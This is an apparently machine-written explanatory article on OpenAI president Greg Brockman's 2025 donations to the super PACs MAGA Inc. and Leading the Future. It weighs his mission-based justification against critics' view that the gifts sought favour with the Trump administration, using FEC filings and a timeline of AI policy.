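# Greg Brockman's explanation of his political giving to MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future

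## Greg Brockman, the two super PACs and what he gave

Greg Brockman is the president and a co-founder of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In September 2025 he and his wife, Anna Brockman, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main political fund supporting President Donald Trump. They gave another $25 million to Leading the Future (LTF), which backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. Neither had given nearly as much to federal politics before. In February 2026 Brockman told WIRED magazine that the gifts serve OpenAI's mission. Critics see the gifts as a bid for favour with an administration whose decisions affect his company. The couple had promised LTF a further $25 million for 2026, but Brockman later decided not to pay it.

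Brockman joined the payments company Stripe in 2010 as its fourth employee and became its first chief technology officer in 2013, according to the Revolving Door Project's critical profile *AI Villains and The Trump Admin*. In 2015 he founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever. He served as its chief technology officer and led the recruiting of its first researchers. Altman, the chief executive, has been the company's public face in Washington. Brockman's political record was so modest that his giving surprised some people close to him, as The Information reported and NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging* repeated.

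### What a super PAC may do and must disclose

MAGA Inc. and LTF are both super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, including money from companies and unions. They may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with campaigns, but they can buy their own advertising for or against a named candidate, which the law calls an independent expenditure. Super PACs appeared in 2010, after the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision and an appeals court ruling that built on it. The courts reasoned that independent spending does not corrupt candidates, so the government has no good reason to limit it.

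Direct gifts to a candidate have a low cap. Altman gave $3,300 each to Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn in October 2024. That was the most the law then allowed, according to *Money in Politics Roundup* (Massoglia, 2025), a briefing from the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money. Anyone who wants to give $25 million to support a politician has to use a super PAC or something like it.

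Super PACs must report the money they raise and spend to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that Schedule A of an FEC filing itemises money received, Schedule B money paid out, and Schedule E independent expenditures. Each Schedule A entry has spaces for the donor's name, address, employer and occupation, and the date and amount of the gift.

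This disclosure can be late and incomplete. The Brockmans paid in September 2025, but the payments appeared in public filings only in January 2026. A super PAC must name its donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. One such nonprofit, Securing American Greatness, gave MAGA Inc. more than $21 million in 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026). The FEC could also enforce little at the time. It lost its quorum in May 2025, and by October, Massoglia wrote, only two of its six seats were filled.

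### MAGA Inc.

Make America Great Again Inc. (MAGA Inc.) was formed on 23 September 2022, according to Wikipedia's *Make America Great Again Inc*. It was the main super PAC behind Trump's 2024 campaign, and InfluenceWatch's *Make America Great Again (MAGA) Inc* puts its independent expenditures in that election cycle at $376.9 million. The Brockmans gave to a different committee, which has the same name but a separate FEC registration. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen says in its *MEMO* that this second committee was formed two days after the 2024 election.

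The new MAGA Inc. aims to support Trump and has no other public spending plan. Its fundraising is unusual because the Constitution bars Trump from running again. It raised $305 million between the 2024 election and early February 2026, according to the Brennan Center. Groups supporting Joe Biden, the only other president to attract substantial super PAC money after winning office, raised $57 million in the comparable period, when he was expected to run again. By February 2026, MAGA Inc. had spent $1.7 million on elections, all of it to help a Republican win a special election for a House seat in Tennessee. It still held $403.5 million at the end of July, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for that month.

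Gifts of $1 million or more made up 96% of the total in the Brennan Center analysis, and donors of $5 million or more supplied 62%. The largest donor was Foris Dax, the company behind the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, which gave $30 million. The pipeline company Energy Transfer and its chief executive, Kelcy Warren, gave a combined $25 million, the same as the Brockmans. The investor Jeffrey Yass gave $16 million, and the private equity investor Konstantin Sokolov gave $11 million. NOTUS reported that Musk gave $5 million in June 2025, weeks after publicly falling out with Trump.

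The Brockmans' gift followed one from Tools for Humanity, another company that OpenAI's Altman co-founded. It gave MAGA Inc. $5 million a week before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to Massoglia.

### Leading the Future

LTF launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its two main backers were Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm founded by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Before the launch, Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, held talks with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*, which takes its text from Wikipedia.

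The launch announcement said LTF would oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or slow the spread of AI's benefits, and the politicians who support them, according to the Fortune report *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). In practice, LTF mainly targets state laws. It wants federal preemption, a single national rule on AI that would override state rules. Its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, complained of "a patchwork of regulation" and chose New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as the first states to work in.

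Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. Moffatt was digital director for the Republican Mitt Romney's campaign and runs a consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee. Vlasto is also a strategist for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for LTF. In 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary.

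LTF also copied Fairshake's structure. The lead committee passes money to two super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an online tracker of the network's money, also lists Building the Future, a later addition that supports candidates who favour data centres. The network's advocacy group, Build American AI, campaigns on policy and, as a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, does not have to disclose its donors.

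The headline figure of $100 million combined pledges of $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and $50 million from the Brockmans, as Massoglia described it in October 2025. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers 15 August to 31 December 2025, shows what had arrived by the end of that year. Andreessen Horowitz's management company paid $25 million on 22 August, and the filing attributes half of it to each founder. Greg and Anna Brockman paid $12.5 million each on 12 September, together almost exactly half of the contributions. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000, and bank interest made up the rest of the $50.3 million total.

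Two other publicly named supporters are missing from that list. NOTUS reported that the investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big instead, which is why Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) has a slightly higher total of $50.8 million. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, does not appear in LTF's filing.

Some reported totals are much larger. Everything-PR, a public relations trade site, reports that the network raised more than $125 million in 2025, but the super PACs' own filings account for less than half of that. The rest is presumably unpaid pledges or money that went to Build American AI.

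### What the Brockmans gave

The filing establishes the amounts, donors and date for LTF. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* cites FEC records showing that each spouse also gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc. Everything-PR also dates the MAGA Inc. contributions to 12 September 2025. If that is right, the couple gave all $50 million on one day. Brockman's largest previous donation was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, which draws on the WIRED interview.

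| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Greg Brockman | Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign | $5,400 | Paid | Attack of the Fanboy, from WIRED |
| September 2025 | Greg Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $12.5 million | Paid | Gizmodo, from FEC records |
| September 2025 | Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $12.5 million | Paid | Gizmodo, from FEC records |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg Brockman | LTF | $12.5 million | Paid | Leading the Future's FEC filing |
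| 12 September 2025 | Anna Brockman | LTF | $12.5 million | Paid | Leading the Future's FEC filing |
| For 2026 | Both | LTF | $25 million | Pledged, not paid | Massoglia for the $50 million pledge, less the $25 million paid |

The couple's gift to MAGA Inc. is about 4,600 times Greg Brockman's 2016 donation to Clinton, and his own half is about 2,300 times that donation. The law capped what he could give Clinton's campaign, but it sets no cap on gifts to super PACs. He could still have given millions to a pro-Clinton super PAC in 2016, and no such gift is on record, so the cap alone does not explain the increase.

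NOTUS gives a lower figure for 2016 than WIRED. It reports that Brockman's largest federal contribution before September 2025 was $2,700 to Clinton, in September 2016. The two figures are probably compatible, with NOTUS reporting the largest single payment and WIRED the total. The limit in that cycle was $2,700 per election, and primary and general elections count separately, so a donor could give one candidate $5,400 in total.

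The gift was also large by MAGA Inc.'s standards. The committee raised about $102 million between 1 July and 22 December 2025, according to the Reuters report *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile* (Singh, 2026). The Brockmans gave $25 million of that, just under a quarter. Foris Dax gave $20 million and Sokolov $11 million in the same period, so these three sources supplied 55% of the money.

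The $102 million that some reports give as MAGA Inc.'s total for the second half of 2025 leaves out the last nine days of the year. NOTUS put the super PAC's receipts at nearly $177 million for the first half and more than $289 million for the full year. That makes the second-half total roughly $112 million, and Brockman gave about 22% of that.

### Why the reported figures differ

Accounts differ on who gave the $25 million to MAGA Inc. Singh credits Greg Brockman alone, as do Bloomberg Law's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) and Schouten's CNN article *Trump’s super PAC builds $300 million cash stockpile, fueling unrivaled fundraising pace*. The Independent's *Trump-affiliated super PAC saw lots of first-time donors giving $1m*, which wrongly calls Brockman OpenAI's chief executive, reports $12.5 million from each spouse, as Gizmodo does. The Brennan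 Center writes that the two "together" gave $25 million.

The total is the same in all of these accounts. The even split is better supported, because Gizmodo takes it from FEC records and it matches the couple's two separate entries in the LTF filing. The reporters who named only Greg Brockman most likely added the two gifts together and used the better-known name.

*OpenAI's Greg Brockman gave $5.5 million to protect the home* (Lake, 2026), an August Fortune article about the couple's donation to save land near a famous pair of bald eagles, contains more serious errors. It says that Greg and Anna *each* gave MAGA Inc. $25 million, but the Brennan Center analysis it cites gives $25 million for the couple jointly. It also says they put $50 million into LTF "earlier this year". The couple pledged that amount in 2025 and paid half of it, in September 2025.

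Lake also quotes an estimate from The Information that the couple had given roughly $75 million to Trump-aligned super PACs, though Lake's own figures add up to $100 million. The Information may have counted promised money as paid, since $25 million to MAGA Inc. plus the whole $50 million pledge to LTF comes to $75 million. The Brockmans actually paid the two super PACs $50 million in 2025.

### Gifts since September 2025

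Andreessen and Horowitz each paid LTF a second $12.5 million on 11 February 2026, completing their $50 million pledge. The Brockmans did not match these payments. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), with data to 31 March, lists the two investors at $25 million each and the Brockmans still at $12.5 million each.

In early December 2026, Citation Needed still listed the September 2025 payments as the only Brockman money in the network. The tracker lists $75.1 million raised by LTF in the whole election cycle. That is exactly the sum of Andreessen and Horowitz's $50 million, the Brockmans' $25 million and Perplexity's $100,000, so the total includes no other large gift.

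Neither spouse is listed as a donor in MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for February or in its July 2026 filing. But those two months account for only about $4.5 million of the $111.6 million that MAGA Inc. took in between January and July, so the filings don't rule out a gift in another month. Gizmodo in June and Lake in August mentioned only the 2025 money when they described the couple's giving to MAGA Inc. None of these records would show a gift to Build American AI.

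## How Brockman explains the giving

Brockman has explained the gifts mainly in a post on X on 31 December 2025 and in an interview that WIRED published on 12 February 2026. He argues that AI will be the most important technology people have ever made, that the politicians who support it are taking a risk, and that helping them is part of making AI benefit everyone. He has explained more fully why he supports pro-AI politicians in general than why he gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a committee devoted to Trump.

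### What he wrote on X in 2025

Brockman's earliest explanation covered only LTF. On 25 August 2025, around the time LTF launched, he wrote on X that he and Anna were supporting it. He presented AI as a way to improve the quality of life of "every person and animal", according to Blockchain News' *AI Policy for Improving Quality of Life*. The site also reports that he argued for "a balanced regulatory approach", though that wording may be the site's own.

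The couple donated to both super PACs in September. That month, Brockman also attended a White House meeting of technology leaders and thanked Trump for how "this administration has really embraced AI", according to the Revolving Door Project.

Brockman's New Year's Eve post came shortly before the MAGA Inc. gift became public. *OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor* (Hayden Field, The Verge, 2026) quotes its main passage. Brockman wrote that he and Anna had "started getting involved politically" that year, including through contributions. He said this reflected their support for policies that "advance American innovation" and for "constructive dialogue between government and the technology sector". He also recommended a "growth-focused mindset" towards new technology and praised the president and the administration for their "willingness to engage directly with the AI community".

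Business Insider's *OpenAI draws a line between the company and a cofounder's political donations* (2026) quotes another sentence from the post, in which Brockman wrote that the United States "must work closely with builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs" so that AI is "developed responsibly at home" and the country stays competitive. Telecom Live's *OpenAI president and co-founder Greg Brockman's long note on AI progress*, which seems to describe the same post, adds that he was pleased to see leaders in Washington taking American leadership in AI seriously.

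Brockman gives two reasons for the donations in his post. The first is that the couple want more laws and executive decisions that help AI develop. The second is the relationship between government and the industry, which he treats as valuable in itself. The second reason applies more obviously to MAGA Inc. than the first, since he credits Trump personally with being willing to talk.

The word "started" is slightly imprecise. Besides his 2016 gift to Clinton, Brockman gave $2,700 in 2018 to Patrick McHenry, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, according to the Revolving Door Project. Both gifts were much smaller than the 2025 gifts.

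### The WIRED interview

Brockman gave WIRED a more personal account, which began with OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. He called AI "the most impactful thing humanity has ever created", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*. He said that "getting that right and making that benefit everyone" matters most. He described the mission as "bigger than companies, bigger than corporate structures", and told WIRED that the gifts serve "team humanity".

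This is a reply to the suspicion that he gives money to help OpenAI. If the cause is larger than the company, he would have the same reason to give if he worked elsewhere, or if a competitor gained as much as OpenAI from the policies he favours. Many of those policies would help the whole industry. A single national rule on AI, for instance, would also apply to OpenAI's rivals.

Brockman told WIRED that he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI. Gizmodo cites a Pew survey that supports his claim about public opinion. Attack of the Fanboy quotes him as saying that a "small number of politicians" are "really putting themselves out there" for AI "despite realizing it's not the most popular thing". He believes they do so because they think AI is important for the country.

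When a technology becomes unpopular, its supporters can either try to change the public's mind or protect the politicians who back it from the consequences. Brockman's remark about politicians is an argument for protecting them. The argument has some force, because a politician who takes an unpopular position for good reasons may lose to one who does not, and outside money can offset that disadvantage. But it holds only if the unpopular position is right. If voters have good reasons to worry about AI, helping politicians withstand their opposition does not obviously serve humanity.

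Brockman also acknowledged that some OpenAI staff disagreed with the gifts, and said that the company had never had complete consensus. That is probably true of any company its size, but it does not address the objection of employees who thought the gifts were larger than OpenAI's business interests required. By his own account, though, he gave for the sake of humanity, so he had no reason to limit the gifts to what would be useful to OpenAI.

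He apparently gave the interview before federal agents killed two people in Minneapolis in January 2026. When WIRED later asked him about the killings, he did not address them directly and instead called AI "a uniting technology" that "can be so much bigger than what divides us today". That description is hard to reconcile with his earlier explanation for his giving, which was that Americans were turning against AI and politicians took a risk by supporting it. It makes more sense as a hope about what AI could become.

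Accounts of the interview sometimes blend Brockman's words with other people's. The line about American innovation comes from the New Year's Eve post. Attack of the Fanboy writes that his spending is about AI policy "rather than partisan alignment", but that is the site's paraphrase of WIRED. "Apolitical" is likewise Gizmodo's word for how he sees himself. His quoted remarks are more limited than these summaries. He says that AI matters more than the things that divide people, which does not commit him to giving equally to both parties, or to Democrats at all.

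OpenAI said the contributions were personal and did not represent the company. The couple had said the same about LTF, according to OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). So Brockman explains the gifts by OpenAI's mission, while both he and OpenAI say the gifts are personal. These statements are compatible if he supports the mission as an individual, which is how he described it to WIRED.

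### What he has said since

In a May 2026 interview, Brockman said that he did not agree with all of LTF's spending. The group's spending had included advertisements against Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. A donor can reasonably support an organisation without agreeing with everything it does, but the more of LTF's spending Brockman disagrees with, the less his stated reasons explain his donations to it.

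In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in September 2026, Brockman described OpenAI's mission in nearly the same terms as he had to WIRED, but did not discuss his donations. He said that the technology is "bigger than the traditional structures and systems" and that OpenAI has changed its corporate structure around a mission that is "invariant". He also recalled that before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, he had run a reading group at Stripe on the long-term future of AI and had concluded that helping AI go even slightly better would be the best use of his career.

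The interview is modest evidence that he is sincere about the mission. He talks about it this way when nobody is asking him about Trump, and he says he has thought this way for more than a decade. The evidence is limited because the mission is so broad that it would explain a gift to a safety research group or to a campaign for stricter AI laws just as well as a gift to MAGA Inc.

Alina Maria Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that by the end of September Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give LTF the second $25 million, and had called the matter "so much of a distraction". That is a practical reason for stopping, and it does not contradict his original argument for giving.

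Brockman has also described himself and Anna as single-issue donors who want to support politicians of any party who favour AI development and oppose excessive regulation. InternetUA's *Дружина співзасновника OpenAI стала одним із найбільших спонсорів Республіканської партії* (2026) reports this in a Ukrainian summary of a Vanity Fair profile of Anna Brockman. It fits the impression of an editor at The Information that Brockman has never held strong political beliefs. The single-issue description is also his most testable statement about the giving because, if it is true, the couple should give according to politicians' positions on AI even when that means giving to Democrats.

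Almost all of this explanation comes from Greg, although Anna gave half of the money in her own name. According to InternetUA, her interest in AI comes largely from her own experience of seeking medical care. Industry sources told Vanity Fair that she plays an independent role in the couple's decisions. Her reasons may therefore differ from his. The hope of better medicine seems closer to the August post about quality of life than to the later argument about politicians taking risks.

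### The argument, step by step

Brockman has never set out his reasoning as a formal argument. The version below combines the posts and interviews and adds one step, the fifth, which his argument needs but he has not spelled out.

1. AI will be the most important technology people have ever created, and making it benefit everyone matters more than the interests of any company. *This cannot be checked now. It is part forecast and part value judgement.*
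2. AI is more likely to benefit everyone if the US government favours innovation and works closely with the people building it. *This can be checked in part, by studying the effects of particular policies.*
3. American public opinion has turned against AI. *This can be checked with polls.*
4. A small number of politicians support AI anyway, at some cost to themselves. *This can be checked politician by politician, from their records and from what their voters think.*
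5. Money given to LTF and MAGA Inc. helps those politicians. *This can be checked in part, because FEC filings show which candidates a super PAC spends money on.*

*Conclusion:* giving to LTF and MAGA Inc. helps to make AI benefit everyone.

The quality of this argument does not show whether it was his reason for giving. He could have sincerely believed a weak argument, or given for other reasons and found a good argument afterwards. The size of the gifts does not show his reason either. InternetUA puts the couple's fortune at almost $30 billion in November 2026, so $50 million is about 0.17% of it, the same share as $500 for a household with $300,000.

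### Does caring about AI's impact lead to these policies?

The first premise gives the explanation most of its emotional force, but it isn't a reason to give to any particular recipient. Bores could accept all of it, and many people who want strict rules on AI want them because they expect AI to be the most consequential technology ever made. They disagree with Brockman about the second premise, that innovation-friendly policy and close cooperation with the industry are the way to get good results.

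There is a reasonable case for that premise. Officials who never talk to AI developers are likely to write poor rules, and a country that falls behind has less influence over how the technology develops elsewhere. LTF's complaint about a patchwork of state laws is part of the same case. But AI companies also profit from lighter rules, so their executives are not neutral judges of which rules are needed. Field notes that OpenAI and other companies lobbied against SB 53, California's AI transparency law.

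Brockman's earlier writing complicates the premise further. In a 2019 blog post, which Field quotes, he and his co-author wrote that it is hard to "change powerful systems" after deployment and concluded that it is "important to address AGI's safety and policy risks before it is created". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Field sees a shift in tone from this post to the "growth-focused mindset" of the later one.

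The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. In 2019 Brockman was writing about when to deal with the risks, and he could still believe that a national law or the companies' own safety work would deal with them better than state laws. He also still used the word "responsibly" in the New Year's Eve post, and in the Stratechery interview he said that safety, security and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) have to advance together with capability.

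The difference in emphasis matters more now that Brockman thinks AGI has arrived or is close. He told Stratechery that "we're into the AGI era now", and that OpenAI's previous model, its new one or the next would cross most people's threshold for AGI. By the standard he set in 2019, the time to address the policy risks was before about 2026. The gifts date from September 2025, near the end of that period. LTF used its money to oppose a sponsor of a law meant to address such risks, and the policies Brockman praised in public were mostly about growth and engagement. To reconcile this with his 2019 view, he would need to say which safety policies he wants instead and how the gifts make them more likely.

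### Why the argument fits LTF better than MAGA Inc.

When LTF launched, Fortune (2025) reported that the group supports state and federal candidates from either party based on their position on AI. If a legislator risks losing votes for supporting AI, LTF can pay for advertising in that legislator's race, which is almost exactly the kind of help Brockman described to WIRED.

Brockman's explanation only partly fits LTF's spending. He spoke about supporting politicians who take a risk for AI, but LTF also spends money to defeat politicians who want more regulation, such as Bores. Defeating an opponent may help the pro-AI side as much as protecting an ally, but it needs a different justification from the one he gave. Bores also took a political risk by sponsoring a law that a very well-funded group opposed.

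Brockman's explanation is much harder to apply to MAGA Inc., which exists to support Trump whatever he does, and AI is only one of the many subjects on which he makes decisions. A donor cannot limit a $25 million gift to supporting the president's AI policy and not his immigration policy, so WIRED's question about Minneapolis was relevant to a gift that Brockman had explained entirely by AI. Trump also does not face the kind of risk that Brockman described, because he cannot run again. By February 2026, MAGA Inc. had spent so little on elections that most of its money had not yet helped any candidate, for or against AI.

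The best defence of the MAGA Inc. gift starts from the president's power, since one friendly president may do more for AI than dozens of friendly legislators. According to Attack of the Fanboy, Trump has moved to ease regulation, speed up permits for large data centres and challenge state AI laws through executive action. MAGA Inc. can spend its reserves on Trump's allies in Congress, who still have to face voters. A large gift may also show other politicians that supporting AI brings rewards. On this view, Brockman gave to MAGA Inc. because the administration had already adopted policies he thought were good for everyone, and he wanted those policies to continue.

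This defence fits the New Year's Eve post, where Brockman praised the administration for engaging with the AI community. But it works only if the gift makes the president more inclined to listen to AI's supporters, or to keep doing what they want. Critics describe the purpose of the gift in much the same way, but they say it was meant to benefit OpenAI, while Brockman says it was meant to benefit humanity.

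## The rival explanation: seeking favour with the Trump administration

Critics think Brockman gave to MAGA Inc. to win OpenAI goodwill from the federal government, which can buy the company's products, delay its releases and try to stop states from regulating it. Their best evidence is the choice of recipient. MAGA Inc. spent so little on elections that the gift did little to put pro-AI politicians in office, but it was a good way for Brockman and his wife to get the president's attention.

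The gift also makes sense as an investment. Most of the couple's fortune of almost $30 billion is presumably OpenAI stock. If goodwill in Washington raised that fortune by 0.1%, the couple would gain about $30 million, more than they gave to MAGA Inc. A purely self-interested donor in Brockman's position could therefore have made the same gift, though this does not show what he intended.

Other donors to MAGA Inc. fit the same pattern. An NBC News analysis reported by The Independent found that a dozen people gave the super PAC at least $1 million in late 2024 and 2025, more than they had ever given to anyone else in federal politics. Its donors included people whose relatives faced years in prison. The Brennan Center notes that many of MAGA Inc.'s large donors stand to benefit from Trump's policies. That makes favour-seeking a reasonable first guess about any new donor of this size. But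 people with a lot to gain from a government usually also have opinions about what it should do, so the pattern can't show which motive led the Brockmans to give.

### Who makes the case, and what they counted

The Information published a profile of the couple in January 2026, *How Greg and Anna Brockman Became MAGA Megadonors*. Its editor, Abram Brown, wrote in a newsletter that the donations "mostly seem like an opportunistic bid to win favor" with Trump. Brown based this interpretation partly on Brockman's apparent lack of strong political beliefs, which fits a single-issue donor equally well. He doubted that the money would buy much, because he thought Trump was too changeable.

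On 30 September 2026, the day after technology executives met Trump at the White House, Public Citizen published a tally of what those executives, their families and their companies had given him. *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026) reports a total of $227 million. Elon Musk accounts for $105 million of it, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google for $23 million each, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia for $1 million. The Brockmans' $25 million would be about 11% of the total.

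The tally covers gifts to Trump's campaign, MAGA Inc. and the inauguration fund, money for projects such as the new White House ballroom, and legal settlements. A settlement differs from a donation because the company also gets rid of a lawsuit. Meta and Google's YouTube each agreed in 2025 to pay about $25 million to settle suits Trump had brought over his suspended accounts, so settlements probably make up most of their totals. The Brockmans' gift was entirely voluntary, so it is better evidence of what the donors wanted than most of the Meta and Google money.

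Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* (April 2026) gives an earlier and broader count. It estimates that large technology companies and their leaders spent at least $653 million "to win favor with Trump and Republicans". Of this, $545 million went to super PACs supporting Trump or other Republicans in the 2024 and 2026 elections, including $361 million that Public Citizen attributes to Musk. The phrase "to win favor" is an assumption about motive, because the public records of these payments would look the same if every donor had simply agreed with Trump.

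*The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants stricter campaign finance law, makes the most general version of the argument. It argues that the industry put money into Trump's incoming administration from late 2024, clearly gained influence over policy from this, and then turned to Congress. It names Brockman among the donors who together gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits before the 2026 midterms.

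The $180 million total includes money from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, a group that opposes the federal preemption LTF wants. The total reflects how much AI companies and investors care about policy, but it is weak evidence that the industry was buying one outcome, because some of the money funded opposite sides of the same dispute.

### The couple's contacts with Trump

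The Brockmans had a good deal of access to the president in the months around the gift. The Information reports that in November 2025 they attended a White House state dinner for the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. They later posted photos of themselves with Musk, Huang and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. That autumn they also attended two other White House dinners and the Kennedy Center Honors, an arts award ceremony in Washington that Trump had revamped.

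Brockman had some of this access before he made the donation. On 4 September 2025 he thanked Trump at a White House meeting of technology leaders, which the Revolving Door Project lists among his ties to the administration. Everything-PR dates his gift to MAGA Inc. eight days later. He could have promised the money before the meeting, but he did not have to give it first to attend.

The later events raise the same difficulty, because other guests had given much less or had taken a different side. On 29 September 2026 Trump held a lunch on AI at the White House. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) published the guest list in *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, and Stanciuc (2026) counted 31 guests in *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*. In *Trump’s $1.8 trillion AI summit table*, King (2026) places Brockman at the president's table, roughly across from Anthropic's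 chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Running an important AI company seems to be enough to get a meeting with Trump. Amodei met him alone the day before the lunch, according to Barmann (2026), in *AI Leaders Powwow With Trump at White House Lunch*. That was better access than a seat at a crowded lunch, even though Anthropic was funding opponents of the president's policy on state laws. Huang, whose total in the Public Citizen tally was $1 million, sat beside Trump at the lunch.

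The gift may still have mattered to Brockman personally. Altman usually represented OpenAI in Washington, but Brockman signed the agreement that came out of the September lunch for the company, according to 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, a Chinese-language summary of a Reuters report. A $25 million donation could have helped make him the natural choice, though his seniority is also enough to explain it.

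### Federal AI policy before and after the gift

If the gift bought decisions, federal policy should have been more favourable to OpenAI after September 2025 than it would otherwise have been. The table lists the main steps in order, with a judgement on whether each would have happened without the Brockmans' money.

| Date | Step | Effect on OpenAI | Likely without the gift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's reporting requirements for AI developers | Favourable | Yes, it came before the gift |
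| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Favourable | Yes, it came before the gift |
| September 2025 | The Brockmans give MAGA Inc. $25 million | | |
| Around December 2025 | Administration withdraws a proposed reporting rule | Favourable | Very probably |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | Favourable | Very probably |
| Early 2026 | Pentagon makes a deal to use OpenAI's technology | Favourable to OpenAI in particular | Unclear |
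| 21 May 2026 | Trump postpones an order on government review of new models | Favourable | Probably |
| June 2026 | Trump signs an order on government access before release | Mildly unfavourable | Yes |
| June 2026 | Government asks OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | Unfavourable | Yes |
| August 2026 | Testing framework exempts American open models | Unfavourable compared with some rivals | Yes |
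| 29 September 2026 | Voluntary safety accord | Mostly favourable | Probably |

The administration had chosen its direction on AI well before the Brockmans gave anything. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). The AI Action Plan followed in July. The Brennan Center (2025) describes it as more than 90 federal actions, mostly meant to help the American industry through deregulation, infrastructure and international dominance, and says much of it echoed industry lobbyists.

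Brockman wrote his cheque two months after the plan, so it cannot have helped to shape it. The timing is less of a problem for a theory about the industry's money. Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and Tools for Humanity had given to MAGA Inc. before the inauguration. Critics can reasonably ask whether early gifts like these helped to shape the plan.

#### The Lever's report on the withdrawn rule

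The most specific accusation comes from the investigative outlet The Lever. In September 2026 its reporter Freddy Brewster linked donations from the technology industry to the end of a proposed rule that would have made AI companies report regularly to the government on their work. Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) summarises the findings. The Biden administration proposed the rule on 11 September 2024, and officials said it was needed to prevent "dangerous accidents". It stayed under consideration until December 2025, when the Trump administration formally dropped it from the regulatory agenda.

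Brewster reported this alongside 2025 gifts to MAGA Inc. from Tools for Humanity in January, Andreessen and Horowitz in March (a combined $9 million), Musk in June and the Brockmans in September. The withdrawal came less than three months after the Brockmans' gift. He also cited documents showing that AI companies had campaigned against the rule.

The dates are suggestive but weak evidence. Donations arrived every few months, so almost any decision in 2025 would have come soon after one. The rule also had little chance of being adopted even before the Brockmans gave. It would have put into regulation a reporting system that began with Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump revoked those reporting requirements on his first day back in office, as the newsletter article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* notes. An administration that had scrapped the policy in January was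 unlikely to adopt a rule to enforce it in December. The companies' lobbying against the rule is better evidence of influence than the donations are, because the companies asked for the result they got.

#### State laws and the Pentagon

Trump signed the order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, three months after the gift. The order served LTF's main aim, so the timing looks bad for Brockman. But *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) reports that Republicans in Congress had already tried in May 2025 to ban state AI regulation for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The Action Plan then proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. By December, an executive order was the obvious option left for Trump, who wanted to override state AI laws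 but could not get Congress to do it.

The order was also worth less than it seemed. Fortune (2026) reported six months later that states were regulating AI more. White House pressure did work in some places. The Next Web (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have required developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety and child-protection plans. It passed a state House committee unanimously, but the White House intervened in February 2026 and stopped it. That helped OpenAI, but also every other large developer.

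The Pentagon deal is a better example for the critics because the benefit went to OpenAI itself. In the opening days of the US war with Iran, Altman struck an agreement for military use of the company's technology. Public Citizen calls the agreement "rushed" and discusses it right after the Brockmans' gift. A donation could plausibly make officials more comfortable with a supplier, but the Pentagon had few companies to choose from if it wanted the most capable models. Without evidence from the negotiations, there is no way to tell how much the gift mattered, if at all.

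#### The turn in 2026

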